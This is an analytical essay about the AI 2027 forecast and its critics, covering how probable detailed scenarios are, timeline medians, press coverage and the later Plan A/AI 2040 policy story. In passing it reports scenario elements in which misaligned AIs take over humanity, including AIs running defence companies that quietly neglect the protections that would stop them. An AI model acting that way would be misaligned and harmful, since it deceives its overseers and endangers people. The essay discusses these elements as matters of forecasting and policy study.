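One judgment can rule out many futures. The team considered an arms race between the United States and China unrealistic unless AI could automate AI research. This excludes one pair of answers to two questions, whatever the answers to the other seven, and so eliminates 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The method makes such judgments visible, which is its main advantage over a story whose author never thought of the alternative.

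The researchers also left out some futures they considered plausible, in which powerful models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because policymakers have more to learn from futures with misuse. This is reasonable for a planning exercise, and the Centre says its scenarios aren't predictive. But it means readers shouldn't assume that each of the ten endings has a one-in-ten chance.

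The split in Plateau also differs in kind from the vote on Agent-4. In early 2027 a company called FrontierAI starts one last training run, using five times as much computing power as any public model. In one ending the new model is only slightly better. Investors panic, but by 2029 AI has become a cheap and useful everyday tool. In the other ending the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. Hackers strip out its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks hits shops, transport networks and local governments.

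FrontierAI's leaders make the same decision in both endings, and the result depends on a technical fact that nobody can choose. The odds are uncertain and the consequences are large, but persuading someone to decide differently at this branch point wouldn't change the result. The branch is useful to a government official who has to prepare for either ending. It is less useful to someone hoping to change which one happens, though the second ending includes some real choices, such as the competitor's decision to release its model and the governments' decision not to stop it.

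Covering five stories also leaves less room for each. Plateau covers mid-2025 to its split in mid-2027 in two chapters, while *AI 2027* takes fifteen to reach October 2027. Plateau reports that FrontierAI's leadership bet on one more training run, but never shows anyone in the company arguing against it.

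## April 2025: prediction, illustration or argument

The Centre for Future Generations says its scenarios aren't predictive. *AI 2027* takes the opposite position on its front page: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It calls the task impossible, comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war in 2027, except that superhuman AI would be even less like anything in the past. It says the attempt is still worthwhile, for the same reason that the American military games out a war over Taiwan.

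Other writers have claimed less for their dated stories. Gwern wrote his to help readers imagine a hard takeoff, and Hammond's, about the order in which AI's dangers arise, works more like a warning.

### What the team wanted from a story

The *AI 2027* team also hoped that writing out a complete scenario would make them notice questions they had missed. Kokotajlo told Collier that, while writing his 2021 essay, he only thought to ask how chatbots would talk about themselves when he reached the year in which it would matter. The question was worth asking even if he got the answer wrong, so this benefit doesn't depend on accuracy. AI Impacts had left forecasting out of its list of purposes for vignettes.

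The *AI 2027* team also wanted to start a debate. Taylor Lunt thought their predictions were "way off" and imagined gloating about it at Christmas 2027, then realised that gloating wouldn't count without a public prediction. So Lunt wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the sort of response the team had asked for. If enough people publish predictions, readers can work out years later who was right, which was another of the team's stated aims.

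Lifland gave another motive in an interview with the legal publication Lawfare, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). He thought society was paying far too little attention to the possibility of superhuman AI, and hoped a detailed story would help. This aim can conflict with accuracy, since the version of events that gets the most attention may not be the most likely one.

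In 2026 Kokotajlo told Collier that he encourages everyone to make ordinary probability forecasts, and that narrative is "a complement to it rather than a substitute". He had said much the same to Frazier less than two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, so he wasn't backing down after a year of criticism. He thinks stories help most when people talk past each other, arguing about "fast versus slow takeoff" while picturing quite different events.

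### Will happen, could happen, worth worrying about

A writer can use a dated story to claim that its events will happen, that they could happen, or that readers should worry about them, and different evidence counts against each claim.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| This will happen | The date passes without the event, or a rival forecaster does better over many such events |
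| This could happen | A step contradicts the rest of the story, has no workable mechanism, or needs people to ignore their own interests for no reason |
| You should worry about this | The danger turns out to be extremely unlikely or easy to survive, or worrying about it makes other dangers worse |

A missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave the event only a 30% chance of happening by then, so judging the first claim takes many predictions. The second claim can hold however many dates are missed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended *AI 2027* because such stories can raise important questions and "illustrate the potential impact of emerging risks", which this one could do even if nothing in it happened on time.

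The third claim needs some probability, but not a high one. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), mostly drafted by language models under human direction, recommends treating AGI the way defence planners treat an invasion of Taiwan. Planners prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, without first agreeing on how likely they are. A 5% chance of losing control of AI would justify a lot of preparation, even though anyone who predicted it would probably be wrong.

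But countless disasters are plausible, and preparing for the wrong one can do harm. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) repeats an example from Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one put weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

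Writers can easily slide from one kind of claim to another. In a review titled *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blogger wrote that the story explores "(or 'predicts')" an AI explosion. An author can exploit this ambiguity by making predictions while the dates are far off, then calling those predictions warnings once the dates have passed. The *AI 2027* team left itself little room to do that because it stated its goal so plainly.

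### Twenty likely steps

The main objection to the story as a prediction is that it can be unlikely as a whole even if every step is likely. Suppose it has twenty independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 80% each, it is about 1%.

The AI sceptic Gary Marcus used much lower numbers in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He supposed that the scenario's “race” ending requires eight independent events and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The combined probability is about one in 26 billion. He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

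This result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, which Marcus didn't argue for. Eight steps at 50% each would give 0.4%, and at 80% each they would give 17%. One of the steps he doubted was the arrival of AI agents that really help with research. He expected agents to remain buggy demonstrations for years, but in 2026 both Collier and Kokotajlo thought useful AI assistants had arrived.

He also assumed independence "for simplicity", but real steps aren't independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research is easy to automate, and that each of the twenty steps has a 98% chance if it is and a 58% chance if it isn't. Every step still has a 90% chance overall, but now all twenty happen about 53% of the time instead of 12%. One step can also make others less likely. The theft of a model might lead a government to adopt rules that prevent the next three events. If you know only that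 each of twenty steps has a 90% chance, the probability of the whole story could be anything from zero to 90%.

This doesn't help a forecaster whose 90% already takes the earlier steps into account. Kokotajlo treats each period as fact before writing the next. If every step has a 90% chance given everything before it, multiplying gives the right answer, 12%, however closely the steps are connected. To get a higher figure, the team would have to argue that the chances are better than 90% or that fewer of the steps matter.

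Marcus blurred a different distinction, between steps that come late and steps that never happen. He wrote that one late step would push back the whole timeline, and that the scenario "falls apart" if any step fails to happen. A late step makes the dates wrong, but the sequence could still happen. Only a step that never happens would give people much reason not to worry.

The same arithmetic applies to every other detailed story, including one in which AI progress stalls in 2026 and nothing much happens. Many improbable stories can also add up to a much more likely outcome. If there were a thousand different routes to an AI takeover, each with a probability of 0.01%, a takeover would be 10% likely. So the objection is a good reason not to expect the exact events of *AI 2027*, but we can infer little from it about the chance of something similar.

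### Why detail convinces people

A story often feels more likely when details are added, even though each detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations.

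In one version, which Rapaport (2007) reprints in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, people ranked eight statements about Linda from most to least probable. In a simpler version, they chose between "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The second sounds more like Linda, and 85% chose it, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

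People may have misunderstood the word "probable", so Tversky and Kahneman also offered students a bet. The students picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up during twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was a shorter one with an extra green added at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer one.

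The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* recounts the experiment closest to AI forecasting, which Tversky and Kahneman ran with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group, whose scenario included a reason for the suspension, gave higher estimates, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

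Each analyst saw only one of the statements, so nobody had the chance to notice the contradiction. Readers of *AI 2027* are in a similar position, since they see a Chinese theft lead to American cyberattacks but never have to estimate the chance of cyberattacks for any reason. This similarity doesn't show how much the story misleads them, but someone could test that by giving one group of readers a bare claim from the story and another group the same claim with its causes attached, then comparing their estimates.

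Writers can also overrate the likelihood of their own scenarios. In a footnote to *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project mentions the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more likely when they are easy to imagine. Someone who has written out one future in detail will find it easier to picture than others.

This makes one of Kokotajlo's arguments for the method harder to assess. He and Lifland had asked groups of people to spend a couple of hours writing out the next few decades of AI. He told Frazier that several then shortened their timelines. They had described the near-term advances they expected, written "dot, dot, dot", put superintelligence 15 years later, and realised that it shouldn't take so long. They may well have found a real inconsistency, but fast progress may also have seemed more believable because they had spent two hours imagining it. Asking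 the same people to write an equally detailed story of slow progress, and checking whether their timelines got longer again, would help separate the two explanations.

### Which details matter

Kokotajlo told Frazier that the real future would probably differ from the story in many ways. On this view, the story only has to resemble reality in the ways that matter. If only five of the twenty steps matter, the chance of getting all five right is 59% if each has a 90% chance of being right, and 33% if each has an 80% chance. The strength of this defence depends on whether the forecasters can identify those five steps in advance.

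An exchange with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shows how hard that is. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepted the story's rapid progress for the sake of argument, though he expected it to take longer, and attacked the ending in which an AI wipes out humanity with bioweapons. *AI 2027* has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin asked why people in such a world would still be so easy to infect. He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, quick detection threefold and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold. A disease that each patient now passes to 15 people would then pass to fewer than one on average, and would die out.

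Kokotajlo (2025) answered in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that by then misaligned AIs would be running the companies that develop defensive technology, and could fund plenty of impressive defences while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop them. He admitted that the story didn't explain what had happened to rival companies, and said the team had been under pressure to keep it simple and short. He also agreed that a real takeover would probably be a lot less "clean", perhaps a messy war, but still thought humanity's position would be grim.

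So the story depended on the concentration of power, while the bioweapon could have been replaced, and readers of the original had no way of knowing this. Buterin found the gap because the story was specific enough to criticise, which is a point in favour of the method. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, then argued that if physical defences take years to install, an honest AI could be six months behind and still help to build them. Kokotajlo thought six months was probably too far behind. People discussing only "fast takeoff" or "AI risk" would not have reached this important disagreement.

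Another commenter, Abram Demski, defended the forecast more broadly, arguing that a superintelligence's real plan would probably be better than anything people could come up with. That may be true, but it means no criticism of the plan could count against the forecast. *AI 2027* had spelled out the AI's strategy precisely to avoid relying on a general claim like this.

Kokotajlo usually challenges critics to write their own scenario. He asked Buterin for a few pages on how people would build the defences, where events would diverge from *AI 2027*, and why the AIs would then fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining, for instance, who could build trustworthy AI advisers in time. This is a fair request of someone proposing a strategy, but less fair to someone who only wants to point out that a step doesn't work, since a critic can find a flaw in a scenario without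 having an alternative.

The team's other defence is that nobody can check a vague forecast. But this is an argument for being specific, and a list of dated claims with probabilities would be easier to check than a story. A story can, however, show how the claims are connected. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether their decisions would change it. A story at least gives them a proposed answer to dispute.

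### What the team concedes

By the autumn of 2025 the AI Futures Project was recommending stories as a way to test policies, and it listed their drawbacks in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. One is that readers fixate on specifics. A story doesn't distinguish a confident prediction from a detail the author had to make up, because sentences like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would put readers off. It also doesn't show which details the conclusion depends on, as Buterin discovered. Footnotes, boxes and supplements can help, but many readers of *AI 2027* missed the supplements.

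Writers who have been concrete about most of a story may also become too confident in the parts they glossed over. The project team thinks abstract arguments leave even more confusion, which is plausible, but its only evidence is its own experience. It relies on outside reviewers to find the confusion that remains in a story. A story also takes much longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy official may never reach the important part.

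The project considers anchoring on one path perhaps the biggest risk. Even the best guess about the future may not be very likely, and a policy that suits only that future could be a poor one. The project proposes writing many scenarios and looking for policies that work in most of them. Kokotajlo told Frazier that with unlimited time, the team would have shown a whole range of possibilities in *AI 2027*.

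Offering more scenarios may not be enough. Montgomery and Nelson warn that people given several scenarios often still anchor on one, and that frightening scenarios make people neglect probability altogether. A story that ends in human extinction is therefore likely to draw attention away from milder ones presented with it. They advise scenario writers to change as little about the world as possible, and they count the idea that a singularity is coming soon as a violation. That rule keeps out a lot of nonsense, but it would also exclude a real break with the past, however good the evidence for it.

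### The science fiction charge

Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of *AI 2027* had felt like science fiction to her, and that many readers had asked why they should trust a sci-fi story. In its review, *Inference* recommended reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader.

Marcus was blunter, calling it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified techniques that he thought were used in place of evidence. The language starts out neutral and becomes more emotional. Interactive graphs make the page look like research. When the story reaches Agent-3, it moves to the president's briefing, so readers learn how officials react to the model instead of how anyone built it.

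Marcus's complaint about missing mechanisms is stronger than his complaints about style. In the story, Agent-2 improves by training on huge amounts of artificial data. Marcus agreed that this works for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an artificial example of what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. The story doesn't explain how Agent-2 gets past this. No one can reasonably expect a forecaster to describe a future invention in working detail, since that would mean having invented it. But without that detail, the case for the date has to come from the trend lines and the team's judgment, and the vivid scenes add nothing to it.

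Marcus called the timelines supplement thoughtful. He thought it made a decent case that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027, while the story has it arriving in March of that year. This is the best evidence that the month-by-month form is more persuasive than it should be. The same team used the same research to give a wide range of dates in the supplement and a single month in the story, and far more people read the story.

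Calling a forecast science fiction doesn't show that it is wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that novelists wrote about cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before any of them existed, and think fiction may be especially useful for imagining breaks in a trend. They don't count the many novels that got the future wrong, so their examples are a reason to read science fiction but not to believe any particular piece of it.

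Some critics worry more about what the story persuades people to believe. JD Vance, the American vice president, said in an interview that he had read it. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* cites that interview to argue that people take the story as a recommendation, whatever the team intended, and see it more as a warning about competition with China than about unsafe AI. Buterin feared readers would conclude that the only way to survive is to build one dominant, well-behaved AI first. He called his own arguments speculative too, and asked people not to act as if the details of either account were nearly certain.

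Marcus initially welcomed the attempt to frighten people into action, but came to think it would backfire. In his view, stories about imminent AGI help AI companies raise money and encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing to spend more on the AI race. He gave no example of an investor who had put in money, or a government that had spent more, because of *AI 2027*. AI companies had already been telling investors for some time that AGI was close when *AI 2027* appeared.

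## A story set earlier than its authors' median date

When *AI 2027* came out, nobody on the team thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. They used that year because it was the most likely single year, or close to it, and the most likely year can come well before the median.

AGI can't arrive before today, but an unexpected obstacle could delay it for decades, so forecasts of it usually have a long tail of late dates. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed. Here is a made-up example, as seen from early 2025:

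| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
| 2027 | 19% | 32% |
| 2028 | 18% | 50% |
| 2029 | 14% | 64% |
| 2030 | 9% | 73% |
| 2031 | 7% | 80% |
| 2032 | 5% | 85% |
| 2033 or later | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but half the probability lies after 2028. A forecaster who believed these numbers could give 2027 as a best guess and still expect to be wrong about four times out of five. Most misses would be too early, because AGI has a 13% chance of arriving before 2027 and a 68% chance of arriving after it. A story set in the most likely year will therefore usually turn out to be too fast, even if the forecast's probabilities are correct.

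Real forecasts can be far more skewed than this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. His 10th percentile was less than three years before his median, and his 90th was more than forty years after it.

### Why the team kept 2027

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, and the team based the story's timeline on it when they began the first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. He said the main reason was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. He also suspected that an earlier slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was why he found the argument convincing.

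By then the team had a complete draft and was revising it. They considered moving the story back by about a year, but decided this would take a lot of extra time and wouldn't really change the implications. Alexander explained the decision on launch day in *Introducing AI 2027*, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change".

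The point about implications is mostly right, since a government with three years to prepare should do much the same things as one with two. But the politics could have changed a lot. The committee votes on Agent-4 in October 2027, and if the story were set a year later, that vote would fall just before an American presidential election.

The story followed Kokotajlo's dates because the team meant it to represent his view. Lifland thought giving one person the final say was better than designing the story by committee. He later said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his and Kokotajlo's. At publication, Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Alexander put his median and those of the other team members in the later 2020s or early 2030s, without giving individual figures.

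The research had brought the two main forecasters' medians closer together. It moved Kokotajlo's later, but Lifland's AGI median went from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave shorter timelines than he expected.

### What readers could have known

Readers who looked could learn that the authors' medians for AGI were somewhat later than 2027. This was in a footnote on the front page, and Kokotajlo mentioned his own later median on social media and in interviews, including one with the journalist Kevin Roose. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a 20% chance of moving at least that quickly.

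However, the introduction to the PDF of *AI 2027* has no such note. A box in the online story also describes AIs going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans during 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". That probably refers to the speed of the change, because the same sentence allows for it being five times faster or slower. But a reader who missed the footnote could easily think it referred to the year.

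On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a paragraph to the front page. In it, they say that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Even Taylor Lunt, who had read the supplements closely enough to write a long critique, mistook the story's date for its authors' median, calling 2027 "an insane median estimate for AI doom". Lunt didn't think more disclaimers would help, because the precise, academic look of the whole project contradicted them. Lifland replied that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to set the story later. He said they had expected far fewer readers, and so had spent more time trying to attract an audience than thinking about how a huge one would read it.

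### The medians after publication

Most of the later history comes from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, and from two updates later that year. In these forecasts, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder is a much lower bar. The superhuman AI researcher comes between the two, but the updates don't focus on it.

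| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

A median moves later as time passes without the event, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. In the made-up distribution, getting through 2025 without AGI would move the median by only about a month. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than two years in nine months, so he had also changed his mind. Lifland's moved by about four years, partly because he corrected errors in the old timelines model and partly because of early results from its replacement, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model.

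In 2026 the medians moved back towards the present. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that progress in coding had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Both men's medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

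By August the team had two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All the methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029.

Kokotajlo's August median was back in 2027, but it isn't directly comparable with the dates in the story. It was for the Automated Coder, whereas *AI 2027* has the more demanding superhuman coder in March and superintelligence by December. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the earlier forecasts were unclear about this. The supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for such slowdowns, but some forecasters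 had explicitly assumed there wouldn't be any.

### "Rolled back his timeline"

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The *Guardian* wrote that Kokotajlo was rolling back his timeline "for AI doom", in a story the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story put autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The eWeek article *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had the subheading "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End".

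The AI Futures Project objected that some of the articles implied it had been confident about 2027, and that several compared an old mode (the most likely date) with a new figure that was not a mode. By default, the new model's website showed the result of a single run with every input set to Lifland's median estimate. That result can differ significantly from the median of many runs with varied inputs. It also reflected Lifland's views, but the articles attributed it to Kokotajlo.

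Comparing a mode with a later median greatly exaggerates the change. Lifland's median for automating coding moved from 2030 to early 2032, a delay of about two years, or somewhat more after allowing for the easier milestone. Comparing the mode of 2027 with a median in the early 2030s makes the delay look like about five years.

Still, the newspapers were right that the forecasters had become less bullish. The *Guardian*'s story also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It quoted a post by Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines already stretched past 2027 at publication and had since lengthened a little more. A reader would have needed the whole article, not just the headline, to work out what had happened.

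The team accepted part of the blame, saying it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's estimates. The team said in the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that its article had any mistakes.

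### Is the most likely year a good choice?

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it slightly disingenuous to set the story in the authors' most likely year when their median dates were later. The critic also worried that once 2027 had passed, the public would dismiss them as always wrong. Lifland replied that using the most likely year was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. By August 2026 the story's dates were outside that range for him. His 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder appears in the story. That doesn't make the choice wrong in 2025, when he put the story's pace at about the 80th percentile.

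Another commenter defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list steps that add up to only four, because each possible delay is unlikely on its own. The four-month version is easier to follow and criticise. This is a good reason to write a story without many delays, but anyone who wants to know when the events are likely to happen needs the median date.

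The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. In the made-up distribution, 2027 is the most likely single year. If the years are grouped in pairs, 2028–29 is more likely than 2026–27, by 32% to 29%. If the pairs start a year earlier, 2027–28 is the most likely, at 37%. Even among single years, 2027 leads 2028 by only one percentage point, which is much smaller than the error in anyone's forecast of AGI. The median doesn't depend on the grouping, and small errors in the probabilities barely move it.

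A mode can also move very differently from a median. Lifland told Filan that he and Kokotajlo still thought the most likely year for AGI was around 2028 or 2029, even though Lifland's median was by then about 2035. Under the same rule, a new story would have been set at least six years before Lifland's median.

It's also unclear what the most likely year should apply to. The most likely date for each event need not give the most likely story. Suppose a forecaster considers only five possibilities:

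| Coding automated | AGI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 30% |
| 2028 | 2029 | 20% |
| 2028 | 2030 | 20% |
| 2029 | 2030 | 15% |
| 2029 | 2031 | 15% |

The most likely year is 2028 for coding (40%) and 2030 for AGI (35%). But a story with both dates has only a 20% chance, and the most likely story puts the events in 2027 and 2028. Something like this could be true of real forecasts. Lifland expects early automation and fast takeoff to go together, because if it takes relatively little computing power and research to automate coding, it probably won't take much more to reach AGI. Fast futures would then resemble one another more than slow ones, which could be slow in many different ways. This might have been a better argument for an early date than the mode for AGI alone, but Lifland said the team hadn't worked out in much detail what it was optimising for.

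### Other ways to date the story

The simplest alternative was to use the median date, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Events would then have been as likely to happen earlier than in the story as later, which is probably what most readers assume about a forecast.

This only works for one event, though. Suppose a milestone takes 1, 2 or 9 years to reach, with equal chances, and the next one takes another 1, 2 or 9. Each step has a median of two years, but the median for both together is ten, because at least one step will probably take nine. Lifland's medians don't add up either. His medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were about three years apart when he spoke to Filan, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. A story that put both milestones at their medians would have a takeoff more than twice as slow as he expected. It would be better to put the first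 milestone at its median and add the median gap to date the second.

The team could also have written two versions, one starting early and one late, to show that the timing was uncertain, as the two endings did for the outcome. But the late version would have needed a different plot. Lifland expects growth in investment and computing power to slow within a few years if AGI doesn't arrive, and he thinks a later start makes a slower takeoff more likely. Writing a second plot would have been a lot of work for a team that had decided against moving one story by a year.

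Printing the distribution beside the title would have taken much less work, and the website could have shown Kokotajlo's and Lifland's curves separately. This wouldn't have prevented every bad headline, but it would have given journalists an old median to compare with the new one.

The title made the problem worse. Lifland told Filan that it contributed to readers focusing on the timelines more than the team had expected, and that some fixed on 2027 exactly. In a survey the team held to choose a name, Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like". Of his top three choices, he now thinks only the third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been an improvement. A commenter told him not to worry, because if AI still looks like a normal technology at the end of 2027, calling the story "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. That may be true of the authors' reputation, but a reader in 2025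 deciding how soon to prepare would have learned more from two curves than from any year in the title.

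## October 2025 to July 2026: from forecast to recommendation

*AI 2027* offered two endings and recommended neither. By October 2025 the AI Futures Project was working on a scenario about what the American government should do instead. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published that month, it explained why it was writing this recommendation as a story. It thought many AI policies turn out to be flawed when someone tries to describe, event by event, a plausible world in which they help.

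The project compared the exercise to bidding for a construction contract. A firm that submits a blueprint and a cost breakdown may still have designed a bad building, but the client can at least rule out firms with no design. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had already used scenarios to look for flaws in AI legislation. The project wanted to make such scenarios a normal requirement, and thought even a one-page story was better than nothing.

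### What the test catches

Some proposals are little more than endorsements of something good. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" and then writes a story about it has to decide which countries vote, what they vote on, and what happens to a company that ignores the result. They may find they have no answers, and can then work some out.

Other proposals, such as retraining, rest on a bad analogy between AGI and earlier waves of automation, after which displaced workers moved into new jobs. If a laid-off accountant in a story retrains as an electrician, the author has to decide how soon automated researchers could build a robot electrician. If they could do it in three years, retraining would achieve very little.

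"Beat China" has a different weakness. Nobody has thought through the consequences. The project quotes Gwern, who supposes that America gets AGI first, with a frightened China a year behind, and asks, "Then what?" America could attack Chinese AI projects, sell China a licence, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth. The slogan doesn't indicate which to choose.

People who propose treaties tend to make optimistic assumptions about incentives. Countries that were racing before they signed will probably look for a way out of the treaty, and the project's equilibrium test should reveal this. The project also suggests asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, a chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or China had time to build its own chip industry.

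A policy can also miss the main problem. The project's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind, and it's hard to see how the threat of a lawsuit would settle that. But if Congress had passed the law in 2026, OpenBrain would have spent more than a year adjusting to it, and might have had better security or more cautious insurers by the time Agent-4 arrived. A fair test would add the law in 2026 and rewrite everything that followed.

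The project accepts that liability may suit someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI, since the courts would still exist to make companies pay. To estimate roughly how likely a modest policy like this is to matter, the project suggests finding a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how much the author had to change their usual forecast to produce it.

### A crash programme for verification

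The project's best example of an inconsistency came from its own draft. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Neither country would trust the other, so each would need to check what was happening in the other's data centres, but much of the technology to do this didn't exist. The authors therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

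In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the technology would take one or two years to prepare. For the two governments to have it when they reach their deal in 2029, someone must start work in 2027 or 2028, before either has agreed to anything. The project says that discovering this changed its real-world policy priorities. Alexander has recommended grants for organisations building the technology.

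The added programme makes the story more consistent, but the story now also needs someone to pay for policing a treaty that doesn't exist yet. That funding is much easier to arrange than the treaty, and people can start on it now, so the authors learned something useful from the exercise.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disagreed, saying that ideas the authors liked had often turned out to conflict with other parts of the plan. The verification episode supports both sides, because the authors found a real conflict but were free to invent whatever would remove it.

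### A forecast with a condition attached

The finished story, *AI 2040*, recommends the plan and predicts what would follow if governments adopted it. It assumes good choices only from America, so it has to give China reasons to join the deal. In the story, China shares America's fears about AI, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave it better off.

Most of these predictions can be checked only if governments adopt the plan. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, according to the notes to Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). That estimate implies at least an 80% chance that the chapters after 2029 can never be checked against events. *AI 2027* didn't have this problem, because it predicted what would happen by default.

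It is also hard to tell where the recommendation stops. In the scenario, America keeps choosing well for years after the deal. Alexander says the authors' "excuse" for this is that voters and politicians come to trust AI forecasters, but that could reasonably count as one more optimistic assumption. The authors wrote a supplement listing their assumptions, and told Krier they wished they had more clearly separated what they wanted from what they expected.

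Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan for the project, called it an optimistic forecast and pointed out that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. The last chapters go from "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" in 2038 to "Beginning to Trust AIs" in 2039 and "Passing the Torch to AIs" in 2040. Ngo wanted a far slower handover, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the authors would prefer a slower one too. Alexander says superintelligence follows so soon after the handover only "for narrative flow", and that if the AIs asked to wait until 2100, people should let them.

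Ngo advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, because the pace after that would depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress in alignment. They kept the dates and put a year in the title, even though the title of *AI 2027* had caused them a lot of trouble. *Europe 2031*, another dated narrative from 2026, also has a year in its title.

### A chapter for each year

*AI 2040* goes back to yearly chapters, the format of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. The table lists some of its main events, based on Rodriguez and Cox and on a summary by SmarterX, whose founder discussed the plan on a podcast.

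| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The American workforce has 165 million people and millions of AI agents |
| 2028 | Data centres cost twice as much as the American military, and presidential candidates consider five plans for AI |
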